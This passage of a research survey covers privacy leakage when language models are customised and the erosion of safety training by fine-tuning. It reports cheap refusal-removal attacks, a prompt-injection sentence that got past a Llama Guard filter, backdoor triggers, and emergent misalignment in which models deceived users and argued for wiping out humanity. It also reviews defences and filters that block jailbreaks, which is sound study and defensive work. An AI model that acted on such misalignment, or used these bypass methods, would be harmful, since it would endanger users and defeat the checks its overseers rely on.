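| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
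| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA gave less protection on the larger models, and these results don't show how much it would protect models with far more than 7 billion parameters.

A published adapter gives the attacker an extra source of information, because anyone can compare it with its public base model. If *L* is the log loss on a record *x*, a simple score is

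*d*(*x*) = *L*(base, *x*) − *L*(adapted, *x*).

Suppose training on a message lowers its loss from 2.0 to 1.4, while the loss on an unused message falls from 1.4 to 1.3. An attacker who looked only at the adapted model's loss would pick the wrong message, but the drop in loss, *d*, is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) used comparisons of this kind on Llama-2 adapters and reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. They note that earlier researchers who judged LoRA safe had tried only one attack.

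Marek and colleagues adapted a Pythia model with one billion weights on six datasets, and their results show how much the choice of attack matters. On the dataset of chat conversations, comparing the LoRA model's loss with a reference model's gave an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing. A stronger attacker, who trained a similar model on other records from the same source, reached 0.86 on this dataset and 1.00 on the other five. With full fine-tuning, the AUC was 1.00 on all six. LoRA therefore seems to reduce copying of the text more reliably than it hides which records were in the training set.

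Ran and colleagues reduced the risk with little loss of usefulness by adapting fewer parts of the model, or by using dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero during training.

### Is prompting more private because no weights change?

Prompting stores nothing in the model, so deleting a demonstration from the prompt removes it from all later queries. An operator can't remove a training record from a model this way, or recall an adapter that strangers have downloaded. But a demonstration can influence every reply until the operator deletes it.

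Duan and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using GPT-2 models with similar accuracy. The table again shows the share of records that the attack identified at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning records |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| CB, relations between sentences | 38.2% | 11.1% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| TREC, types of question | 4.9% | 2.3% |

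Prompting leaked more on every dataset, which contradicts the claim that it is more private. This is probably because each of the four demonstrations has a large effect on the answer. However, the figures vary widely between prompts, and on TREC prompting leaked less when the researchers allowed 10% false alarms.

GPT-2 is also old, and the comparison might come out differently on current models. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the larger GPT-2 model leaked less about its demonstrations than the smaller one, but the LoRA results above show larger models leaking more. None of these studies makes an equivalent comparison on a current model.

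Fine-tuning can also change how a model handles other people's information. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless examples with no privacy violations made models share personal details in the wrong settings. Putting 32 to 256 demonstrations of very proactive assistance in the prompt had no significant effect on this behaviour. Prompting may therefore do less damage than fine-tuning to how a model handles personal information in general, but it may also expose the examples it uses more.

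### Hiding one record in a noisy vote

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect what an outsider sees. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of private examples that differ in one record. A procedure *M* that uses some randomness is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. Suppose an answer has a 1% chance of appearing when a certain patient's message is left out. Leaving *δ* aside, including the message can raise that chance to at most 2.7% if *ε* is 1 and 55% if *ε* is 4, while at 8 the formula no longer sets a limit.

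*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) applied this to demonstrations by holding a vote. Suppose the clinic has 40 labelled messages and splits them into ten groups of four. When a new message arrives, a program sends it to the model ten times, each time with a different group as demonstrations. Seven replies are "urgent" and three are "routine". The program adds random noise to each count, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and releases only the label with the higher total.

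If *a* groups vote "urgent" and *b* vote "routine", the chance of releasing "urgent" is

Φ((*a* − *b*)/(*σ*√2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a 7–3 vote and a *σ* of 2, this is 92%. Replacing one patient's message can change only one group's vote. If the vote becomes 6–4, the chance of "urgent" falls to 76%, so an outsider who sees one label can't tell with confidence which vote took place.

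The chance of "routine" roughly triples, from 8% to 24%. Leaving *δ* aside, this alone requires an *ε* of at least 1.1, because exp(1.1) is about 3. The guarantee has to cover every possible vote, so the true *ε* is higher. Raising *σ* to 5 brings the two chances of "urgent" closer together, at 71% and 61%, but the program then returns the minority answer to a 7–3 vote 29% of the time. Noise does little harm when the groups agree, and with a *σ* of 2 it would almost never overturn a 10–0 vote.

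An attacker who could repeat the same query indefinitely could average out the noise. Privacy loss therefore adds up over queries, as Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) point out in *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*. In the simplest accounting, ten answers with an *ε* of 1 each have a total *ε* of 10. Wu and colleagues planned for 10,000 queries and drew a new random sample of about 40 examples from 8,000 for each one, so a given record was used in about 0.5% of the answers. The clinic's 40 messages would all be used in every answer, so the clinic would need much more noise for the same guarantee.

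### How much accuracy the noise costs

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3 models, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. An *ε* of 1 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on film reviews and 6.7 on news topics, compared with the same vote without noise. An *ε* of 8 lowered it by at most 0.4 points on either.

Romijnders and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B at an *ε* of 4, with each example voting separately. They also tried adding up the log probabilities that the model gives each label, while limiting the influence of any one example. With this method, an example that leads the model to give a label a probability of 95% counts for more than one that leads it to give 60%.

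| Method | AG News | DBpedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Noisy vote, 8 examples | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Noisy vote, 25 examples | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Softer method, 8 examples | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Softer method, 25 examples | 87.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% |
| No privacy, 8 examples | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| No privacy, 25 examples | 87.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

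With only eight votes, the noise reduced performance so much that on two datasets the operator would have done better with no examples. The softer method lost only 1.2 to 2.6 points with eight examples. However, its published algorithm sets the noise for a single response, so ten responses could bring the total *ε* to 40. At an *ε* of 1, the researchers' membership attack was close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

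Voting doesn't work directly for free text, because two long replies are rarely identical. Joo and colleagues grouped replies by meaning, added noise to the grouping, and used public examples to help produce the final answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on medical questions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.82 at an *ε* of 1 and 3.11 at 8, compared with 3.24 for the same method without noise. Public examples alone, taken from a different website, scored 2.75, so the private records added little at the strictest setting.

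An operator can also generate artificial demonstrations with differential privacy, as *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) proposes. The finished examples can be reused for any number of queries without further privacy loss. In Romijnders and colleagues' tests, this approach reached 76% to 82% at an *ε* of 4, but it used about 100,000 private examples.

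Differential privacy can also protect fine-tuning by adding noise to the gradients. In Marek and colleagues' tests of LoRA, an *ε* of 8 lowered the stronger attack's average AUC to 0.71 on data resembling the pre-training text and 0.64 on other data. At an *ε* of 0.1, the averages were 0.52 and 0.58. Ran and colleagues found that differential privacy did not reduce the risk to their adapters without making them less useful.

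These guarantees limit what someone can learn from the model's answers, but the company that runs the model may see much more. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) examined four private methods for adapting closed models. All four revealed users' queries to the provider, and three also revealed large parts of the private data. The fourth protected that data only by using an open model on the operator's own machines. A clinic that sends its ten groups of messages to a hosted model therefore shares them with the provider before the vote begins.

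## Does customising a model weaken its safety training?

When a clinic fine-tunes a chat model to sort its patients' messages, the model may start answering harmful requests that it would previously have refused. This can happen because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that safety training did.

Researchers measure this by sending the model a list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the attack success rate, which is the share of requests it answers. Some studies count every reply without a recognisable refusal as a success, while others count only replies that a second model judges harmful.

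### How few examples it takes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5's safety training by fine-tuning it on about ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of that fine-tuning at under $0.20. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less safe, so a customer could do this by accident.

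Later open-weight models are no more resistant. In tests by Zhang, He and colleagues, customising Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful questions and answers raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. The rate rose to over 98% on models of similar size from Mistral and Qwen.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) trained LoRA adapters for six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights, varying the number of harmful examples from 5 to 100. The models refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests before training, and none refused more than 6% after training on 100 examples. The number needed to break a model's refusals differed between models, so ten examples is not a general threshold. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may need more or fewer.

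### What harmless data does

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three models on school mathematics problems or database code. The table shows the attack success rate after different numbers of passes through the training data.

| Model and training data | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
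| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

The damage was greater with longer training and with code. *Safety at One Shot*, which shares several authors, gives five figures that match the five-pass column exactly, but its sixth, 18.5% for Llama after training on code, does not, so one of the papers probably has a misprint.

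Other studies found little damage or none. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that harmless training at a suitable learning rate raised Llama 3's attack success rate by only about 3%. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with three billion weights on 5,000 ordinary instructions for one pass, and it refused more harmful requests afterwards. Harmless data may or may not weaken a model's safety training, so an operator has to test the finished model.

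An attacker can also deliberately use harmless data to weaken safety training. Li and colleagues overtrained models on ten question-and-answer pairs on everyday topics such as building a birdhouse. Refusals fell from 74% to 6% on the Llama model and from 100% to 22% on a Qwen model with four billion weights. A filter that checks uploads for harmful content would not remove any of these pairs.

### Are refusals decided in the first few words?

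One proposed cause is that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply *y* to a request *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

A reply that opens with "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably continue as an answer. If safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, fine-tuning can undo it by changing only those probabilities.

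Defences based on this idea partly work. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared four methods that act during training, and DeepAlign, which protects the first tokens, did best in every comparison. After five passes through 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama succeeded 4.6% of the time with DeepAlign and 95.5% of the time without a defence. After 20 passes, the rate with DeepAlign rose to 26.4%.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples, then measured how likely it was to begin its reply to each of 110 harmful requests with a refusal. That probability was above 90% for 32 requests, yet 22 of those replies went on to give harmful content. Across all 110 requests, 83 replies began with a refusal and then turned harmful. The first words influence what follows, but safety after fine-tuning also depends on the rest of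 the reply.

### Does safety depend on a small part of the weights?

The other proposed cause is that refusals depend on only a few features of the weights, which later training can easily disturb. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared the gradients for refusing harmful requests with those for learning mathematics or code. The safety gradients lay mostly along a few directions, while the task gradients spread over many more. The two kinds of gradient often partly opposed each other, which would explain why learning a harmless task can weaken refusals.

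A direction of this kind can involve a small change to every weight, so it doesn't identify a part of the model that someone could lock. Lee and colleagues tested whether such a part exists. They ran a damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's internal vectors at one layer with the original's. In Llama, which has 32 layers, doing this near the middle restored refusals. They then froze every layer up to and slightly beyond that point and repeated the attack.

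After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models refused at most 3% of requests despite the freeze. The training had damaged the later layers instead, and copying vectors now restored Llama's refusals only when it was done near the end of the model. The experiment showed where the first attack had disrupted refusal, but a new attack could disrupt it elsewhere.

The damaged models could still recognise harmful requests. In Tian and colleagues' tests, they answered 97% to 98% of harmful requests, yet a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' internal vectors, with an AUC above 0.97. Lee and colleagues found that base models with no safety training separate the two kinds of request almost as well. This ability therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training, and fine-tuning breaks the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing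 it.

### Defences before and during fine-tuning

Before anyone fine-tunes a model, its developer can try to make the safety training harder to undo. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite such changes. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), Vaccine slowed the loss of safety when a little of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but when 30% was harmful, the model became about as unsafe as one tuned with ordinary LoRA.

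Methods that act during fine-tuning have more information to work with. Some constrain each update to the weights. Let *u* be the update that the task calls for and *s* a direction of length 1 that strengthens refusals. If *u* · *s* is negative, the update would weaken refusals, and the program can remove that part:

*u*′ = *u* − (*u* · *s*)*s*.

If *u* is (3, −2) and *s* is (0, 1), the new update is (3, 0). The model still learns from the first number, but the change that would have weakened refusals is gone. The method works only as well as *s* is estimated, and it slows learning if the task needs the removed part.

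*SaLoRA* (2025) applies a similar restriction to LoRA adapters and reports that it kept a model about as safe as the original under a *jailbreak*, an attack that adds text to a harmful request to get past a refusal. Li and colleagues retested the method in 2026 with harmless data and with data that was 5% harmful.

| Model and training data | Refusals before training | Refusals, ordinary LoRA | Refusals, SaLoRA |
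|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights, harmless | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights, harmless | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights, 5% harmful | 82% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights, 5% harmful | 100% | 6% | 12% |

Ordinary LoRA accounts for 13 of the 17 points in the rise from 82% to 99%. The test had 100 requests, so the other four points represent only four requests. With harmful data, SaLoRA lowered the attack success rate only from 94–96% to 84–88%, so it is little use against an attacker, though it may help a customer with clean data.

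Freezing layers also works only when a small share of the examples is harmful. When 5% were harmful, Lee and colleagues' freeze kept Llama's refusal rate between 74% and 92% while the adapter still learned its task. When 15% were harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data contains a few bad examples by accident, but an attacker can include more.

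Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safe examples. It did better than Vaccine in *SafeTuneBed*. But when Li and colleagues added 200 harmful examples to a training set of about 2,000, Lisa reduced Llama's harmful replies only from 89% to 78.5%.

### Filtering the training data

The results were much better when the defence removed harmful examples. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate what each example would do to the model instead of judging how harmful its text looks. They use a safety score *S*, which is the model's score for "I" minus its score for "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. If *g* is the gradient of the training error on one example and ∇*S* is the gradient of the safety score, the example's harmfulness is

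*h* = *g* · ∇*S*.

A training step of size *η* moves the weights by −*ηg*, which changes *S* by about −*ηh*. For example, if *g* is (2, −1) and ∇*S* is (3, 1), then *h* is 5 and a step of 0.01 lowers the safety score by about 0.05.

GradShield first trains the model on all the data and tests its safety. If the model fails, GradShield scores every example, removes those with unusually high scores and trains again. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training.

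Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 98% with no filter, 75% with OpenAI's content filter, 7% with Meta's Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield. The model learned to summarise equally well in each case. In another test, the 100 added examples contained no openly harmful material but taught the model to see itself as completely obedient. The attack success rate was then 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield.

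GradShield was weaker when most of the data was harmful. With 90% harmful examples, the rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering. The method also relies on its safety test to decide whether to release a model. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded backdoors and data disguised with a cipher, either of which could produce a model that passes the test but misbehaves later.

### Repairing the model afterwards

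Zhang, He and colleagues repaired damaged models by fine-tuning them for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, which they chose using a search program. On models damaged by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 95.5% to 0% for Llama, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen. Mistral and Qwen became slightly safer than they were before the damage. For GPT-4.1, the repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI allows.

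The paper also compared several defences on Llama 2 after harmless training on database code. The model is old, but the comparison shows how much each method reduces accuracy and how much processor time it takes.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success | Score on the code task | Extra processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
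| Lisa | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Constraint on the first tokens | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS, a safety signal for each token | During | 0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Antidote, which deletes harmful weights | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| One-example repair | After | 0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of 0%, so evaluating a repair also requires checking whether the model refuses harmless requests. Scores on the original task are a partial check, but database questions rarely sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of whether the model refuses harmless requests that do.

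Repairs can also fail against a different attack. Zhang, He and colleagues removed a backdoor that made Llama answer harmful requests after a trigger. Li and colleagues tried to remove another such backdoor by training on 50 refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen, but rose from 82% to 88% on Llama.

Lee and colleagues tested a repair that needs no examples. It treats the weight change from fine-tuning as a sum of rank-1 pieces and deletes the two strongest. The repair restored refusals in four models after short fine-tuning runs that updated only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary variations in the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it defeated it by spreading the weight change over more pieces.

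### Who controls the training

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers can use all of these defences. It can inspect the data, limit which weights change, and add safety examples that the customer can't remove. It can also test the fine-tuned model, repair it or refuse to release it, and run a separate filter on its replies.

SafeHold, a defence by Tian and colleagues, depends on this control. The provider adds eight harmful requests with full refusals to every training job and penalises any shift in the model's first-token probabilities on those requests. SafeHold lowered the average attack success rate by 72 points compared with undefended training, and the models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

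The publisher of open weights can act only before fine-tuning. An attacker who downloads the model can leave out the filter, unfreeze the layers, skip the repair, and try different settings until the refusals disappear. The publisher can't see this happening or withdraw the copy. Lee and colleagues mention one defence, TAR, designed to withstand hundreds of training steps, but the attacker chooses how many to run.

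OpenAI will therefore remove one route for such attacks by closing self-serve fine-tuning, but this won't affect open-weight models. The 2023 attack showed that a provider's control over a hosted service doesn't by itself make the service safe. The provider has to use that control, and its defences have to cover harmless-looking data as well as openly harmful examples.

### When narrow training has broad effects

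Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

This is called *emergent misalignment*. It differs from a loss of refusals, in which the model complies with a user's harmful request. Researchers have since produced it by training models on wrong medical or financial advice, and even on some harmless data. They disagree about the cause. One explanation is that bad examples strengthen a malicious character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. Another is that the model infers a harmful intention from the examples.

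Most studies follow Betley and colleagues in reporting a single rate, based on as few as eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead measure eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items:

- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
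- invented facts
- flattery of the user's opinions

Researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the bad answers in the original datasets caused the increase, not the subject or format.

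If a behaviour's rate is *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

A rise from 10% to 28% gives a Δ of 0.2, because the increase of 18 points is a fifth of the 90 points between 10% and 100%. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the lowest scores. Qwen's result may partly reflect its unusual design, because the LoRA adapters reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

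Deception increased the most overall, and help with weapons the least. The single rate roughly indicated the total change but did not show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The insecure-code dataset had an average single rate of zero across the eight models, but an average discrimination score of 0.18. Each combination was trained only once, so another run could give somewhat different profiles.

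### Safety scores and capability

A model can seem less safe after customisation because it has become less capable. Ministral had the highest score for emergent misalignment, but its accuracy on general tests also fell by 6.7 points, so some of its invented facts may be ordinary mistakes.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a more extreme case. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some of the models had learned to answer everything with a single letter or word. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, even though an answer like "B" can't help anyone do harm.

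They recommend choosing the training settings that give the best accuracy on the task, as an operator would, and measuring safety at those settings. This avoids comparing a well-trained model with one that can barely write a sentence. With settings chosen this way, safety often got worse in the first pass or two through the training data and then recovered. Their two models with eight billion weights ended about as safe as they began.

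This conflicts with Zhang, Ma and colleagues' finding that damage kept growing, even though both groups used Llama-3.1-8B and the same mathematics dataset. They used different harmful questions and different judges, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that either choice can change the conclusion. Results also varied by test in Li and colleagues' work, where before any attack the Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests in one test, 74% in another and at most 2% in a third.

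Refusal counts and safety ratings also measure different things. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies for both refusal and safety, and the two scores disagreed on about 11% of them. Most of these replies contained no recognisable refusal, but Llama Guard rated them safe. Freezing layers made such replies more common, and many of them included a legal or ethical warning. Llama Guard's ratings show that freezing reduced the harm somewhat on all six models, but it would appear to have failed completely if only refusals were counted.

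## Can defenders use a few examples as well as attackers do?

About ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of GPT-3.5's safety training, but defenders can also benefit from how little data a model needs. Many providers run a *filter*, a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests, replies or both and blocks the harmful ones. If a filter can learn a task from a few examples, it may be able to learn a new jailbreak from the first cases anyone notices. Updating the filter also doesn't change the main model's weights, so the main model keeps what it has learned.

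### Learning a jailbreak from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on six known kinds of jailbreak, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading up to it gradually over a conversation. The paper assumes that a provider can't recognise every harmful reply in time to stop it, but can find some afterwards by slower methods such as human review.

The provider starts with one or more successful attacks of one kind. A language model summarises the trick and makes 1,000 attempts to write new prompts that use it to make other harmful requests. The provider then trains the filter on these variants and an equal number of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues did this by training a rank-8 LoRA adapter for Llama Guard 2, a filter with eight billion weights. They then adjusted the score at which the filter blocks a request, so that its refusal rate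 on the training data stayed the same as before.

With one example of each kind of attack, this defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three protected models. It cut the success rate of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. In the cipher attack, for instance, the examples used a Caesar cipher or number codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

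Peng and colleagues also tried four updates that need less computation than fine-tuning. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to search for. The patterns worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on variants, probably because a pattern depends on particular wording. Another put the five most similar known attacks in the filter's prompt as demonstrations and was less effective than fine-tuning on both tests.

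The generated variants cut the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned system from 12% to about 1.3% when all 1,000 attempts per kind were used. The researchers kept the size of the training set constant by repeating examples, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though among the models in between, a stronger generator did not always lead to a lower rate.

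The quality of the variants matters because a filter trained on a harmless question labelled as an attack learns to block it. In one case, the generator was supposed to write a request for a bomb, but it wrote a question about how to build an emergency warning device from household items.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase from fine-tuning minimal, but they measured it on WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that this overlap probably explains part of the good result.

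One of the six attacks fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and at first it never got past the Llama Guard filter. It succeeded once the researchers added a sentence to each message to tell the filter that the message was safe. A filter built from a language model can therefore be vulnerable to prompt injection too.

### From a benchmark to a commercial filter

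That experiment is now two years old. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduced a filter that adapts when a request looks unlike its training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has been updating a commercial filter at the security company Sangfor since April 2026.

SESG needs at least 30 examples of a new threat, and a person must confirm that the threat is real. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. The current filter classifies each sample eight times, and SESG keeps all the samples that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter with 1.7 billion weights on these samples and everything kept from earlier rounds.

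The table shows results for two threats. The gambling requests used ordinary language on a subject the old filter didn't cover, while the role-play attacks put familiar harmful requests into a fictional scene.

| Threat | Attacks caught, before | Attacks caught, after | Harmless requests blocked, before | Harmless requests blocked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
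| Role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The old filter already caught most role-play attacks, but only by also blocking two-thirds of harmless role-play. The easy samples were important, because the gambling filter blocked 8.8% of harmless requests when Ming and colleagues trained it only on the difficult ones.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work and six hours of training on eight H100 processors. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on the other, an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly.

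These are the developers' own figures, and they drew the main tests from Sangfor's traffic. The filter also did well on three attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers, with *F1* scores of 92 to 97 out of 100. If *P* is the share of blocked requests that were harmful and *R* the share of harmful requests that the filter blocked, then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 on false claims about disputed territory, compared with 99.1 for Sangfor's latest filter. The false claims read like normal text, so AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual and did not adapt.

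### A written policy in the prompt

An operator can avoid training by giving a general filter a written policy. In 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for this, gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 and 120 billion weights, according to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). They reason about whether a text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, puts the policy in the developer's part of the prompt and the conversation in the user's part, which should make it harder for the conversation to override the policy.

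As with any prompt, the policy is quick to edit, but the filter has to process it with every request. Any reasoning the filter writes out adds delay.

Accuracy depends heavily on the policy and the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained filters to list which rules an AI agent has broken, given any numbered set of rules from a user. The version with four billion weights was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. On the second, it was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which is too often for a filter that blocks requests automatically.

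Training for the specific task still seems to help. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted jailbreaks better than Llama Guard when given the same 14 categories of harm, but worse than a model trained to draft an answer and check it before replying. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that existing filters, as released, classified 45% to 77% of requests correctly, while fine-tuned filters classified 87% to 89% correctly. Even the smallest fine-tuned filters reached that level, although part of the gain probably comes from training on data that resembled the test.

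### Demonstrations of good refusals

In-context learning offers another defence that requires no training. The operator puts examples of harmful requests and good refusals in the main model's prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced both this defence and the matching attack, which uses examples of a model complying with such requests.

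A fixed set of refusals may not resemble a new attack. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore keep about 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and retrieve those most similar to each new request. When a new attack appears, they add 100 examples of it. The table shows average attack success rates on three small open-weight models, measured with some of the attack data from *Rapid Response*.

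| Attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a warning label in place of a refusal | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hiding the request in a writing or coding task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Translating the request into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

Retrieval worked better on all three, but one in five attacks of the first kind still succeeded. With four refusals per request, running a knowledge benchmark took 81.4 seconds, up from 48.9, and the search model needed an extra 29 GB of memory. The models' average score rose from 64.4% to 68.0% on coding, fell slightly from 70.3% to 69.1% on mathematics, and stayed at 63.3% on general knowledge. Those tests show that the models can still do ordinary work, but they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. False alarms are most likely on requests like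 these.

Chen and colleagues argue that *Rapid Response* requires repeated fine-tuning, which is expensive and can cause forgetting. But the best method in *Rapid Response* fine-tunes only the filter, so any forgetting is confined to it.

The evidence on false alarms is better for a related method. *Membrane* (2026) stores what a filter has learned from earlier conversations as readable entries. On attacks new to both systems, it had an F1 of 90.9, compared with 88.9 for a fine-tuned filter. It wrongly refused 3.6% to 5.4% of harmless requests, while the fine-tuned filter refused 17.5% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning on text written in the style of attacks seems to have made the filter prone to refusing harmless requests in that style. Peng and colleagues may have avoided this by readjusting the blocking threshold. Adding an entry takes one call to a language model, and an operator can delete a bad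 entry, whereas a bad update to the weights is hard to find.

The version with the least overhead uses a single fixed refusal demonstration. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) adds it at the end of the prompt, so the overhead doesn't grow with the number of harmful examples an attacker includes. But *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the original refusal demonstrations fail when the attacker can write the opening words of the model's reply.

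### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also turn written rules into training data before anyone has seen an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with a "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, it forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and replies for each subject. Other programs translate and paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreaks, and the developer fine-tunes filters on the results.

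With these filters, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to less than 5%, including on types of disguise absent from the training data. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of production conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their false-alarm rate was higher on questions about chemistry.

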